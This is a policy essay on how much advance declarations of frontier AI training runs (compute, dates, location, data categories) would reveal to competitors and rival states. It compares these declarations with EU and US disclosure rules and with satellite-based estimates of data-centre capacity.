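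Outsiders already try to estimate the time between training runs. gw guessed from the labels on OpenAI's loss chart that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra or another model built on the same pretraining. That would leave room for a run of three to four months, the usual outside estimate for the largest runs. If both start dates had been declared, gw could have calculated the interval.

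### A delay that Anthropic chose to disclose

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, voluntarily disclosed part of a training schedule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that argues for slowing AI development but against stopping it. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company did this to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters, and that no incident had prompted it.

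According to Rojas, Amodei neither named the model nor gave a launch date, but a competitor can roughly forecast the release. If the run starts in mid-January and takes three to four months, it ends between mid-April and mid-May. Adding the gaps in the table of earlier models gives a release between mid-May and mid-October 2027. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety and security work, so competitors also learned something about its priorities.

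Because the disclosure was voluntary, Anthropic could decide when to make it. Competitors learned of the planned November start only after the company had abandoned it. If Anthropic had been required to file a form a month ahead, recipients would have seen the original date in October and then a correction, whether or not the company was ready to explain the change.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) couldn't tell how much Anthropic was giving up. Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young thought an employee would expose such a deception. A record of Anthropic's past runs would help show whether the company usually waits six weeks between them, but it would also reveal the timing of its development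 to competitors.

After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Mandatory dates would make a delay easier to verify, but they wouldn't measure how much it slowed progress. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up some of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the six-week delay. The group found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the model is roughly right, a rival that moved its whole forecast back by six weeks would be seriously mistaken.

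### What location shows

"US Midwest" is a vague entry, but the rival can combine it with the size of the run. If each of the 100,000 chips needs about two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the run needs a steady 200 megawatts. Only a limited number of sites in the region could supply that much to one group of chips, so the rival may be able to narrow the search to a short list. A competing company would benefit mainly from learning which cloud provider or builder the declarer depends on. Companies don't always keep a run's location secret. In March 2026 Altman said at a public event that OpenAI was training a model in Abilene, Texas, that he hoped would become the best in the world.

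A series of locations and sizes shows how well a state can mobilise computing. A government may know how many advanced chips a rival country has bought without knowing how many can work together on one model, which requires power, cooling and fast connections in the right place. The three invented forms show that one region could support three times as much computation per second in December as in March. A foreign planner would find that more useful than an import total, which includes chips still in storage or serving customers.

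If the same forms showed a country's largest companies repeatedly splitting their runs between distant regions, a likely explanation would be that no single site had enough electricity. That would matter to a rival government deciding whether to restrict chip exports, because new restrictions do less immediate damage to a country that can't power the chips it already owns. Daley adds that patterns of chip availability and outages may show how reliable a country's computing base is, although a form with only a region and a start date wouldn't include them.

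Some sites serve both companies and governments. Daley notes that one cluster, a large group of connected chips, may support commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley also notes that inspectors who check a declared run could learn which sites do national-security work. Exempting secret work wouldn't completely solve this. If a site declared a large run every quarter, then declared nothing for six months while still using full power, a foreign analyst could reasonably suspect that the government had taken it over. The government could hide the change by leaving all its commercial sites off the form too, but then inspectors couldn't use the location field to check compliance.

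### Date and place together

A rival that knows both when and where a run will happen might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build a system that could give it lasting dominance. Its options would range from covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and thought fear of sabotage could deter states from reckless projects, much as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. They also recommended building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would harm fewer people.

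A government that had already decided to act would get a deadline of 29 May and a region to search from the invented form. The date would probably be more useful than the region, because a building with a 200-megawatt power supply is hard to hide but looks much the same from outside whether its chips are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

Critics of MAIM doubt that states can observe each other well enough for it to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that counting chips and data centres can miss an advance in algorithms. A government could then overlook a real threat, or attack in response to an imagined one. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with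 nuclear deterrence and worried that a doctrine of preventive sabotage could be destabilising.

If Arnold is right, declarations could reduce the risk of an attack based on a false alarm, since a government that sees an honest form knows that the run is smaller than it feared. But declarations would also make a deliberate attack easier to plan. Which effect is larger depends on how close the rival already is to attacking, which declarations can't measure.

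An attack might also achieve less than the attacker hoped. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if a copy survived elsewhere, the developer could resume the run from that copy on other chips. The attack would then delay the model and start a crisis without ending the programme.

Withholding the date until the run is over would remove most of the targeting risk, but it would defeat the purpose of Daley's treaty, which is to give each side warning. Daley argues that a system that detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The location is easier to leave out, because a recipient needs advance notice of the start to respond but can often do without the address unless it plans to inspect the site.

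### What training data show about a model's purpose

Public web text and computer code, two of the five data categories on the invented form, reveal almost nothing because every leading developer uses them. Protein and genome sequences suggest the company wants its model to be useful in biology, perhaps for designing drugs. The licensed scientific papers support that guess a little, since the company paid for them.

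More detailed entries would reveal more. If the company had collected unusually large amounts of Hindi and Indonesian text, a competitor might expect a launch in India and Indonesia. If it had listed court filings and commercial contracts, lawyers would be the likely customers. A named data partner is often the best clue, because a company that pays for a licence usually has a definite plan for the data. If a competitor learned that the company had licensed case notes from a hospital group, it could start work on its own medical product or approach other hospital groups first.

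States have different reasons from companies to be cautious about declaring training data. A list of the languages in a defence ministry's training data could show which countries its intelligence analysts study. A large collection of radar images would suggest that the model is for military surveillance, though farmers and shipping companies use radar images too.

Biological data are especially hard to interpret. Daley cites the arms-control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Genome sequences can likewise help a model design either a vaccine or a pathogen. A suspicious government can learn from a declaration of such data that the ability may exist, but not what the developer intends to do with it.

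Developers usually publish descriptions that are too general to support any of these inferences. In April 2026 Anthropic described the training data of Mythos Preview as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models. In June it used the same wording for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both system cards discuss the models' hacking and biology abilities at length, but a competitor who read only the paragraph on training data wouldn't have suspected these abilities.

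### Public summaries in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. A California law, AB 2013, has required a similar document since 1 January 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the law's main requirement, a "high-level summary of the datasets" that addresses at least twelve topics.

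| Subject | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | A broad range for each type of data | Number of data points, as a range or an estimate |
| Sources | Large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Licences | Whether the developer has commercial licences | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Dates | Period of web collection and latest date of any collection | Period of collection and date of first use in development |
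| Purpose | No separate entry | How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose |

The EU template uses banding, which means companies report a range instead of an exact figure. Its highest range for text is over 10 trillion tokens. The invented run would fall in this range whether the company trained on 51 trillion or 114 trillion tokens, so the summary would barely help a rival calculate the model's size.

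The web domains reveal more. A large developer has to list the top 10% of the domains it collected data from, ranked by the amount of content it took. A competitor could look for clusters of medical, legal or foreign-language sites. But the list wouldn't show how much weight the developer gave each site in training, and many of the same sites would appear on any developer's list. For licensed data, the developer can report that commercial agreements exist without naming the partners, whose names are the detail most likely to reveal a planned product.

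California law requires a developer to describe how its datasets further the system's intended purpose, so a competitor may not need to infer that purpose. But the description could be as broad as "to make a useful general assistant". The law also exempts systems built for national security, military or defence purposes and offered only to a federal agency, which excludes the cases where the data would be most sensitive for the American government.

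Under both laws, a developer publishes the summary when it releases the model, and by then anyone can test whether the model is good at biology or speaks Hindi. Recipients of the invented form would see the data categories before the run began, while a competitor still had time to respond. The summaries do reveal some dates, such as when the developer stopped collecting data or first used a dataset. Over several models, those dates could show competitors how long the company takes to go from collecting data to launching a product.

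### The xAI lawsuit

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's central argument, that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The privacy association IAPP (2026) describes claims under three amendments to the US Constitution. xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts, and takes its property without compensation, contrary to the Fifth. Under the Fourteenth, it objects that the law is too vague about how much detail a developer has to give.

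These claims conflict somewhat. Publishing a "high-level summary" would destroy few trade secrets if it can be as general as Anthropic's paragraph, but xAI has much more to lose if the state can demand dataset names and precise quantities. Its vagueness complaint is partly that it can't tell which standard applies.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) supports xAI's view that data are commercially important. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han took an open training method and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data over those years was equivalent to having 12 times as much compute, and the improvement in methods to having 3.7 times as much. The test results were noisy, and the invented run is 78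 million times larger, so the ratio between the two gains may be quite different at the frontier.

Even if data matter that much, a summary may not reveal what makes them valuable. The newer datasets in the experiment were better partly because their makers had improved how they extracted, selected and filtered text. If a competitor learned that xAI used a particular collection of web pages, it would still have to work out which pages xAI discarded. It would gain more from the name of a useful source it had never considered.

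California defends the law as consumer protection. In a July 2026 brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Attorney General Bonta argued that the summaries help people choose between AI models and called them "classic commercial speech". The label matters because American courts give governments more freedom to require factual statements about products than to compel other kinds of speech. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports disclosure on broader grounds in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that large technology companies control what the public can learn about systems that increasingly shape online life.

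CAIDP, a policy group that backs the law, also objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming trade-secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that xAI owns the material, but American law can protect a secret compilation even when every item in it comes from somewhere else, because competitors may not know which items the owner chose.

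On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). In May xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, to overturn that decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026). CAIDP expected an opinion before the end of the year, but the court does not appear to have issued one by early December. Until it rules, the law stays in force, and companies that offer generative AI to Californians have to publish their summaries. CAIDP notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

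## How much could rivals find out without a declaration?

Outsiders can already find many of the largest AI data centres and estimate how much power they use, but they know much less about what the owners run inside them. A declaration's marginal leakage, or what it adds to a rival's knowledge, can therefore range from almost nothing to a lot, depending on the rival.

### Measuring the change

Suppose a competitor expects the invented run to use about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP but could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^27. The form narrows this to a factor of 1.1 either way, or 7.1 × 10^26 to 8.6 × 10^26. Some doubt remains because the planned run may end early or overrun.

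Information theorists measure such a gain in bits. One bit halves the range of plausible answers. Since these errors are multiples, the ranges have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

bits gained = log2(log(old factor) / log(new factor))

The competitor gains about 3.5 bits when its estimate of the compute narrows from within a factor of 3 to within a factor of 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the range becomes about 11.5 times smaller, which takes about 3.5 halvings. If the competitor had already known the compute to within a factor of 1.2, it would gain less than one bit.

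How much outsiders know varies a lot in practice. In *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI sorts its figures for models' training compute into three grades, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Rival's error before the form, either way | Epoch AI's grade | Range before the form (FLOP) | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 31 | Speculative | 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^28 | 5.2 |
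| Factor of 10 | Likely | 7.8 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^27 | 4.6 |
| Factor of 3 | Confident | 2.6 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^27 | 3.5 |
| Factor of 1.2 | None | 6.5 × 10^26 to 9.4 × 10^26 | 0.9 |

The formula assumes that the rival's earlier range was sound. A competitor that was wrongly sure the run would use 3 × 10^26 FLOP would learn far more from the form, including that its estimation method was flawed. Bits also don't measure damage. A competitor might learn from a single bit that it can't afford to match the run, and that could matter more to it than the other two and a half bits.

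### What satellites and permits show

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that it covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, though Epoch's 90% range runs from 30% to 79%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff find and measure data centres. They start with news reports, company statements and social media, then search satellite images. When they read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

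Satellite images usually show the equipment that cools a data centre's chips, though not the chips themselves. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that the cooling units stand around the building or on its roof. Analysts count the units and their fans, then convert the count into power using a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They estimate the number of chips from the power, using sales data to guess which chips the owner had at the time.

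Permits can reveal planned construction, which photographs can't show. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the applications can show the number of generators, the owner's name, blueprints and buildings that don't exist yet. Many local governments put these documents online. Plans change, so a permit is better evidence of what a company intended to build than of what it built.

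The power estimates have been fairly accurate in the few cases where someone could check them. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimate was equally close in the only other case where it knew the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other kind of reference value, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

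Those checks make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted its formula to fit the reference values. The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, and each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

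The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports a wider range for xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with estimates of 200 to 500 megawatts based on its cooling equipment, compared with a published figure of 300. Satellite images were more useful for correcting a false impression about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel appeared to be only nearing completion in August. A rival that relied on the announcement would have expected the site to be ready too early.

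### From a building to a training run

A rival that knows a site's power can estimate a run's compute only roughly. Suppose it has found the 200-megawatt site for the invented run. Its power figure might be wrong by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the usual chip utilisation in large runs, which adds a factor of about 1.3. Assume that the rival can guess the run's duration and its share of the site to within a factor of 1.5 each, and the combined effect of chip type and number format to within a factor of 2. If all five errors went the same way, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of eight. If they were independent, they would partly cancel, and the estimate would typically be within a factor of about 2.7 either way.

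That is close to the factor of 3 in the worked example, but only for a rival that has found the right building and knows a large run is about to start there. Without that knowledge, a factor of 10 seems more realistic.

Papers published after a training run can make the estimate much better. If a developer gives the number of parameters and training tokens, outsiders can calculate the compute directly, which is why Epoch AI has high-precision figures for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI has only low-precision figures for them. For some closed models, Epoch AI estimates compute by comparing their test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It classes its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because the estimate depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

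Outsiders can rarely check an estimate of a closed model's training compute, since a company that hides the inputs seldom publishes the total later. Anthropic's December 2026 announcement is a partial exception. If its limit of 10^26 FLOP applies to the Opus 4 models, Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 was more than three times the actual figure. Although he follows the subject closely, his guess would also fall outside the range that Epoch AI calls confident.

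### Accounts, sales records and leaks

Company filings are good evidence of budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research computing in January 2026 as they prepared to sell shares. Since both had published most of their models, Epoch AI could estimate the cost of the final training runs and compare it with that spending. Final runs took a minority of the research compute at both companies, as at OpenAI in 2024, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. A rival that assumed the whole research budget went to one training run would badly overestimate the size of that run.

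OpenAI has also disclosed its total computing capacity, measured in electrical power, as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A rival can use figures like these to calculate the most computing the next training run could use.

Chip sales put an upper limit on the computing power available worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how governments might enforce AI agreements, use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and another 1.12 million only to China. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

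Job advertisements are weaker evidence. A company that suddenly advertises for twenty cooling engineers in a small town is probably building there, and one that advertises for virologists may be planning work in biology, but neither advertisement gives a date or a number. Still, the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten collected for finding hidden projects include monitoring where AI researchers work.

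Leaks can be much more specific than any of this. In September 2026, unnamed sources described DeepSeek's plan to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (TechNode 2026, citing Bloomberg). They also said the chips would answer users' requests rather than train models, a distinction a satellite can't show. But rivals can't count on a leak when they need one, and they may not be able to tell a genuine leak from a planted one.

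Governments can add intelligence that the public doesn't have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests thermal images, because a working data centre may stay at nearly the same temperature all day, and existing techniques for detecting underground construction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) adds the records of firms that supply specialised data-centre parts. Intercepted messages or a source inside the company could reveal nearly everything in a declaration. Public estimates are therefore the minimum a well-equipped state knows, and a declaration may reveal less to such a state than to a small competitor with only a search engine.

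### What stays hidden

Almost all this evidence concerns capacity and reveals little about how an owner divides a cluster's time. Epoch AI estimates the total compute of five leading developers but combines research, training and everyday use. Cloud contracts are often secret, so outsiders may know a building in detail without knowing which company's models run there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared a database of large clusters with the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025 and found a plausible match for about half the runs. It placed Grok 3 in Memphis but found no site for GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

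It is harder still to tell when a training run starts. Analysts can see when a building begins to operate, sometimes from the blur of a moving fan, but the chips may spend months on other work before that run. Even the date a new cluster starts operating is uncertain. The dates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* mostly come from public announcements, so they are probably a few weeks to a few months late.

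Failed runs leave the least evidence. Epoch AI estimates training compute from reports about a model, from the model's design or from its test scores, and a run that produced nothing usable may leave none of these. Unless an employee talks, a rival may never learn that a company spent $650 million on a failed run. A company that files a declaration before every run would create a permanent record of the ones that fail.

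Secret state projects would escape both the estimates and the declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total speed). One automated classifier they cite missed only four sites in its sample, all of them below that size. But they assume the owner isn't hiding the site. If a government disguised the building, they say, nobody could fully rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

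A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, could finish the hypothetical run in about 114 days. A state that hid one such site very well could therefore do a run of this size without declaring it, while an honest rival declared its own.

Of the items on the form, the region adds the least to what a determined rival already knows, and the compute figure adds a moderate amount. The start date and the existence of the run are mostly new to the rival, and a system of advance notice has to include both.

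### Why equal forms can look unequal

Rivals can learn a lot about an open society without a declaration, from public permit files, listed companies, local newspapers and former employees who talk. A closed state publishes less and can punish people who reveal more. If both fill in the same form, the closed state therefore gives its rival more new information.

The worked example assumes that foreigners can guess the size of the open state's next run to within a factor of 3 and the closed state's to within a factor of 10. If both states then declare their runs to within a factor of 1.1, the range of plausible values shrinks about 11.5-fold for the open state (3.5 bits of information) and 24-fold for the closed one (4.6 bits).

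The closed state can reasonably complain that it reveals more by declaring. The open state can complain that its rival has read its permits for years and given nothing in return, and that the declaration it receives is less reliable. If an American company understated a run, a utility's records or an angry engineer might expose it, whereas a false declaration from a closed state could go undetected for a long time. Each government could therefore understand the bargain correctly and still believe it was getting the worse half.

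### How visible is Chinese computing?

China has become more secretive about its supercomputers. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, announcements of Chinese supercomputers frequently led to American sanctions in the late 2010s and early 2020s, and in 2022 China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking. American controls on chip exports then gave owners another reason to keep quiet, especially those with smuggled chips. After outsiders cited Chinese web pages in public reports, some of the pages disappeared or came back with malware. To protect its sources, the paper does not disclose its method of finding Chinese systems.

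Yet they estimated that they had found 10–20% of China's computing performance, about the same share as in the United States. They even did slightly better with Chinese training runs, finding a plausible cluster for about two thirds of the largest. Their coverage of individual companies was poor in both countries. They found 3% of ByteDance's most advanced Nvidia chips and none of Tencent's, but also none of Apple's or Amazon's. These figures stop in early 2025 and count only what a few researchers found, which may be less than could be found.

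Evidence from 2026 also suggests that large Chinese sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data centre in Inner Mongolia building by building. In March 2026 Epoch AI's analysts saw water vapour above the cooling towers of one building but none above its neighbour, which still had a crane over it, and concluded that the neighbour wasn't fully working. By May they could see the neighbour's fans turning and cars parked in front. A local government notice about a third building helped them forecast when it would open. They put the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

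They couldn't see the hardware, so they inferred the types of Huawei chip from what was available at the time. They guessed how full the racks were from a reported occupancy rate for the whole district.

At another site in Inner Mongolia, the uncertainty is instead about who owns and uses the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that the site has 123,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete the invented run in about 93 days on the same assumptions as before, or roughly twice that if the chips had to use a 16-bit format. It lists ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user. A declaration from ByteDance that named the region and the compute might settle whether it is.

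Chinese officials and companies also disclose information when it suits them. According to Tom's Hardware, the Shenzhen city government announced that a team including Huawei had carried out later-stage training of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Huawei chips. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes China's official figure for its total AI computing capacity, 788 × 10^18 operations per second in June 2025. Because several Chinese developers publish their models, foreigners can sometimes calculate a Chinese model's training compute more precisely than GPT-4.5's.

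The United States is more open than China only in some ways. Its land and electricity records are more open, but the leading American developers hide their models' size and training, so declaring those details might reveal more about their models than about their Chinese competitors' models. China's larger secrets seem to be which company uses which site and where the chips came from.

Even a bare compute figure could harm China if it suggested that Chinese companies were using smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs records to work out how many chips each country has. If Chinese companies declared more computation than the known supply could perform, American officials could calculate the difference and look for smuggled chips. The figure would add little information,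 but the consequences for the declarer would be serious. Beijing might care less about how precise the compute field is than about whether Washington could use it to enforce export controls.

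## How do AI laws protect what developers report?

No EU or American law in force requires a developer to file anything as detailed as the invented form before a training run. These laws protect developers mainly by requiring less information or requiring it later. Their confidentiality rules limit what officials may do with the information, but leave governments considerable freedom to share it with each other.

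| Regime | What developers report | When | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | That a model is or will be above 10^25 FLOP; other documents on request | Within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | A list of these models |
| California's SB 53 | Serious safety incidents; summaries of the risks of using models internally | Within 15 days for incidents; usually every three months for summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, with redactions |
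| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious safety incidents | Within 72 hours | A new state office | Safety frameworks, with redactions |
| US federal proposal of 2024, abandoned | Training planned for the next six months, security measures, test results | Every quarter | Commerce Department | Nothing |
| US federal process of 2026 | The model itself, for testing | Up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | No official details so far |

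### Europe's two-week notice

The EU's notice is the closest thing in current law to a training-run declaration. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the rule, gives a developer at most two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold or the developer knows that it will. If the company on the invented form planned to sell its model in Europe, it would know before training began that the model would pass the threshold. At 10^20 operations per second, the run would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and finish at 78 times that amount. The notice could therefore be due before 1 March, and the Commission might learn of the run about as early as a recipient of the invented form.

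The notice can be brief, because the developer has to show only that the model meets the condition. It could show that the figure is above 10^25 without disclosing that it is 7.8 × 10^26. But rivals mostly don't know that a run exists or when it takes place, so the Commission has to protect the fact that it received a notice at least as carefully as the notice's contents. A developer can also argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, which would exempt it from some duties, but it would then have to describe the model in much more detail.

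The same article requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to comment even on which model versions were available in the EU.

The article doesn't say when officials must add a model to the list, and the timing affects how much the list would reveal. If they waited until the model's release, rivals would learn little, since they would already assume that a frontier model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If they added it as soon as they received the notice, rivals could learn of the training run months before the launch.

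### Exact figures for some, ranges for others

Officials have to ask developers for most other details. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can request a developer's technical documentation, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Most leading developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that includes a standard *Model Documentation Form*.

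A developer fills in this form but keeps it until the AI Office asks for particular items and states the purpose and legal basis of its request. National authorities must send their requests through the AI Office. An intruder who copied the office's files would therefore find only what the office had already requested. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

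Margoni and King (2026) call the Act's approach a "tiered transparency architecture". The form has one column for the AI Office, one for national authorities and one for downstream firms, which build their own products on the model. Suppose the invented run produced a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, all of them active, from 88 trillion tokens. The main technical entries would look like this:

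| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Nothing |
| Parameters | 1.5 × 10^12 | Over 1 trillion | Over 1 trillion |
| Training data | 8.8 × 10^13 tokens | 9 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
| Duration | 90 days; 9 × 10^6 chip-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Energy | 4.3 × 10^5 MWh | 4.3 × 10^5 MWh | Nothing |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP | Nothing |

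The ranges protect the developer less than they seem to. The compute entry tells a national official only that the run used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, but the official could work out a much better figure from the last row. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the official can divide 3.0 × 10^17 by 200,000 to get 1.5 trillion active parameters. Multiplying this by six and by the rounded token count gives 8.1 × 10^26 FLOP, within 4% of the figure that only the AI Office is supposed to see.

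This would work less well if the company had trained on some of its data several times or spent much of the compute on reinforcement learning. The official could then make a second estimate from the energy entry. The chips assumed earlier use two kilowatts each and deliver 10^15 operations per second, so 4.3 × 10^5 megawatt-hours corresponds to 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if the official misjudged the chips' efficiency by a factor of 1.5, the compute would be between 5.2 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

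Reporting a figure as a range protects it only if nobody can calculate it from the other entries. The Commission could prevent this by giving national authorities ranges for energy and inference as well. These authorities don't compete with developers, and they may need some of the details to supervise risky products built on the model. But the EU has 27 member states, and each authority that holds the entries is another place they could leak from.

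The form has no field for the region or the start date. It does have one for the model's release date, so a company would normally complete the form once competitors could test the product. A leaked copy would help them estimate how efficiently the company trains, but not prepare for the launch.

Downstream firms, some of which compete with the developer, receive much less, but they do get a general description of how the developer filtered and transformed its training data. Patel and Han's experiments suggest that such methods are commercially valuable. However, the recommended length is only 300 words, and a developer could probably keep the description as vague as the paragraphs in Anthropic's system cards. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires anyone who receives information from the form to keep it confidential and secure.

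### What officials may do with a file

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives the AI Act's confidentiality rule in full. Everyone who helps to apply the Act has to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and national security. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for their work, must secure what they receive, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

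Deleting old records helps address Daley's warning that a rival could analyse them years later with better AI, and it limits what a thief could take in one attempt. But old records are also kept to check a developer's new claims against its earlier ones. An office that had deleted the March declaration would find it harder to notice that the December run was implausible.

Article 78 also has exceptions. It refers to the EU's trade-secrets directive, which protects some disclosures by journalists and by people who expose wrongdoing in the public interest. An official who revealed that a developer had lied about a dangerous model might therefore have a defence. Authorities can also still issue warnings and exchange information across borders. When one national authority shares information in confidence, the others must consult that authority before disclosing it, but the article doesn't give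 the developer a right to be consulted.

The penalties fall mostly on developers. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and warns that developers may be fined for answering inaccurately as well as for refusing a request. Article 78 itself sets no penalty for an authority that loses a file.

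### The American declaration that never took effect

The United States once came close to a system of regular declarations. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. Three months later the administration began requiring AI companies to share "vital information", including safety tests, with the Commerce Department, according to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024).

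Besides tests, the order required companies to report ongoing and planned training of models above 10^26 FLOP and how they protected the models' parameters from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Together, these reports would have covered most of the invented form, but not its data categories.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. Each would have covered activity planned for the next six months, so the department could have learned of a run starting on 1 March as early as the previous September. With the invented form, the department would get only one month's notice.

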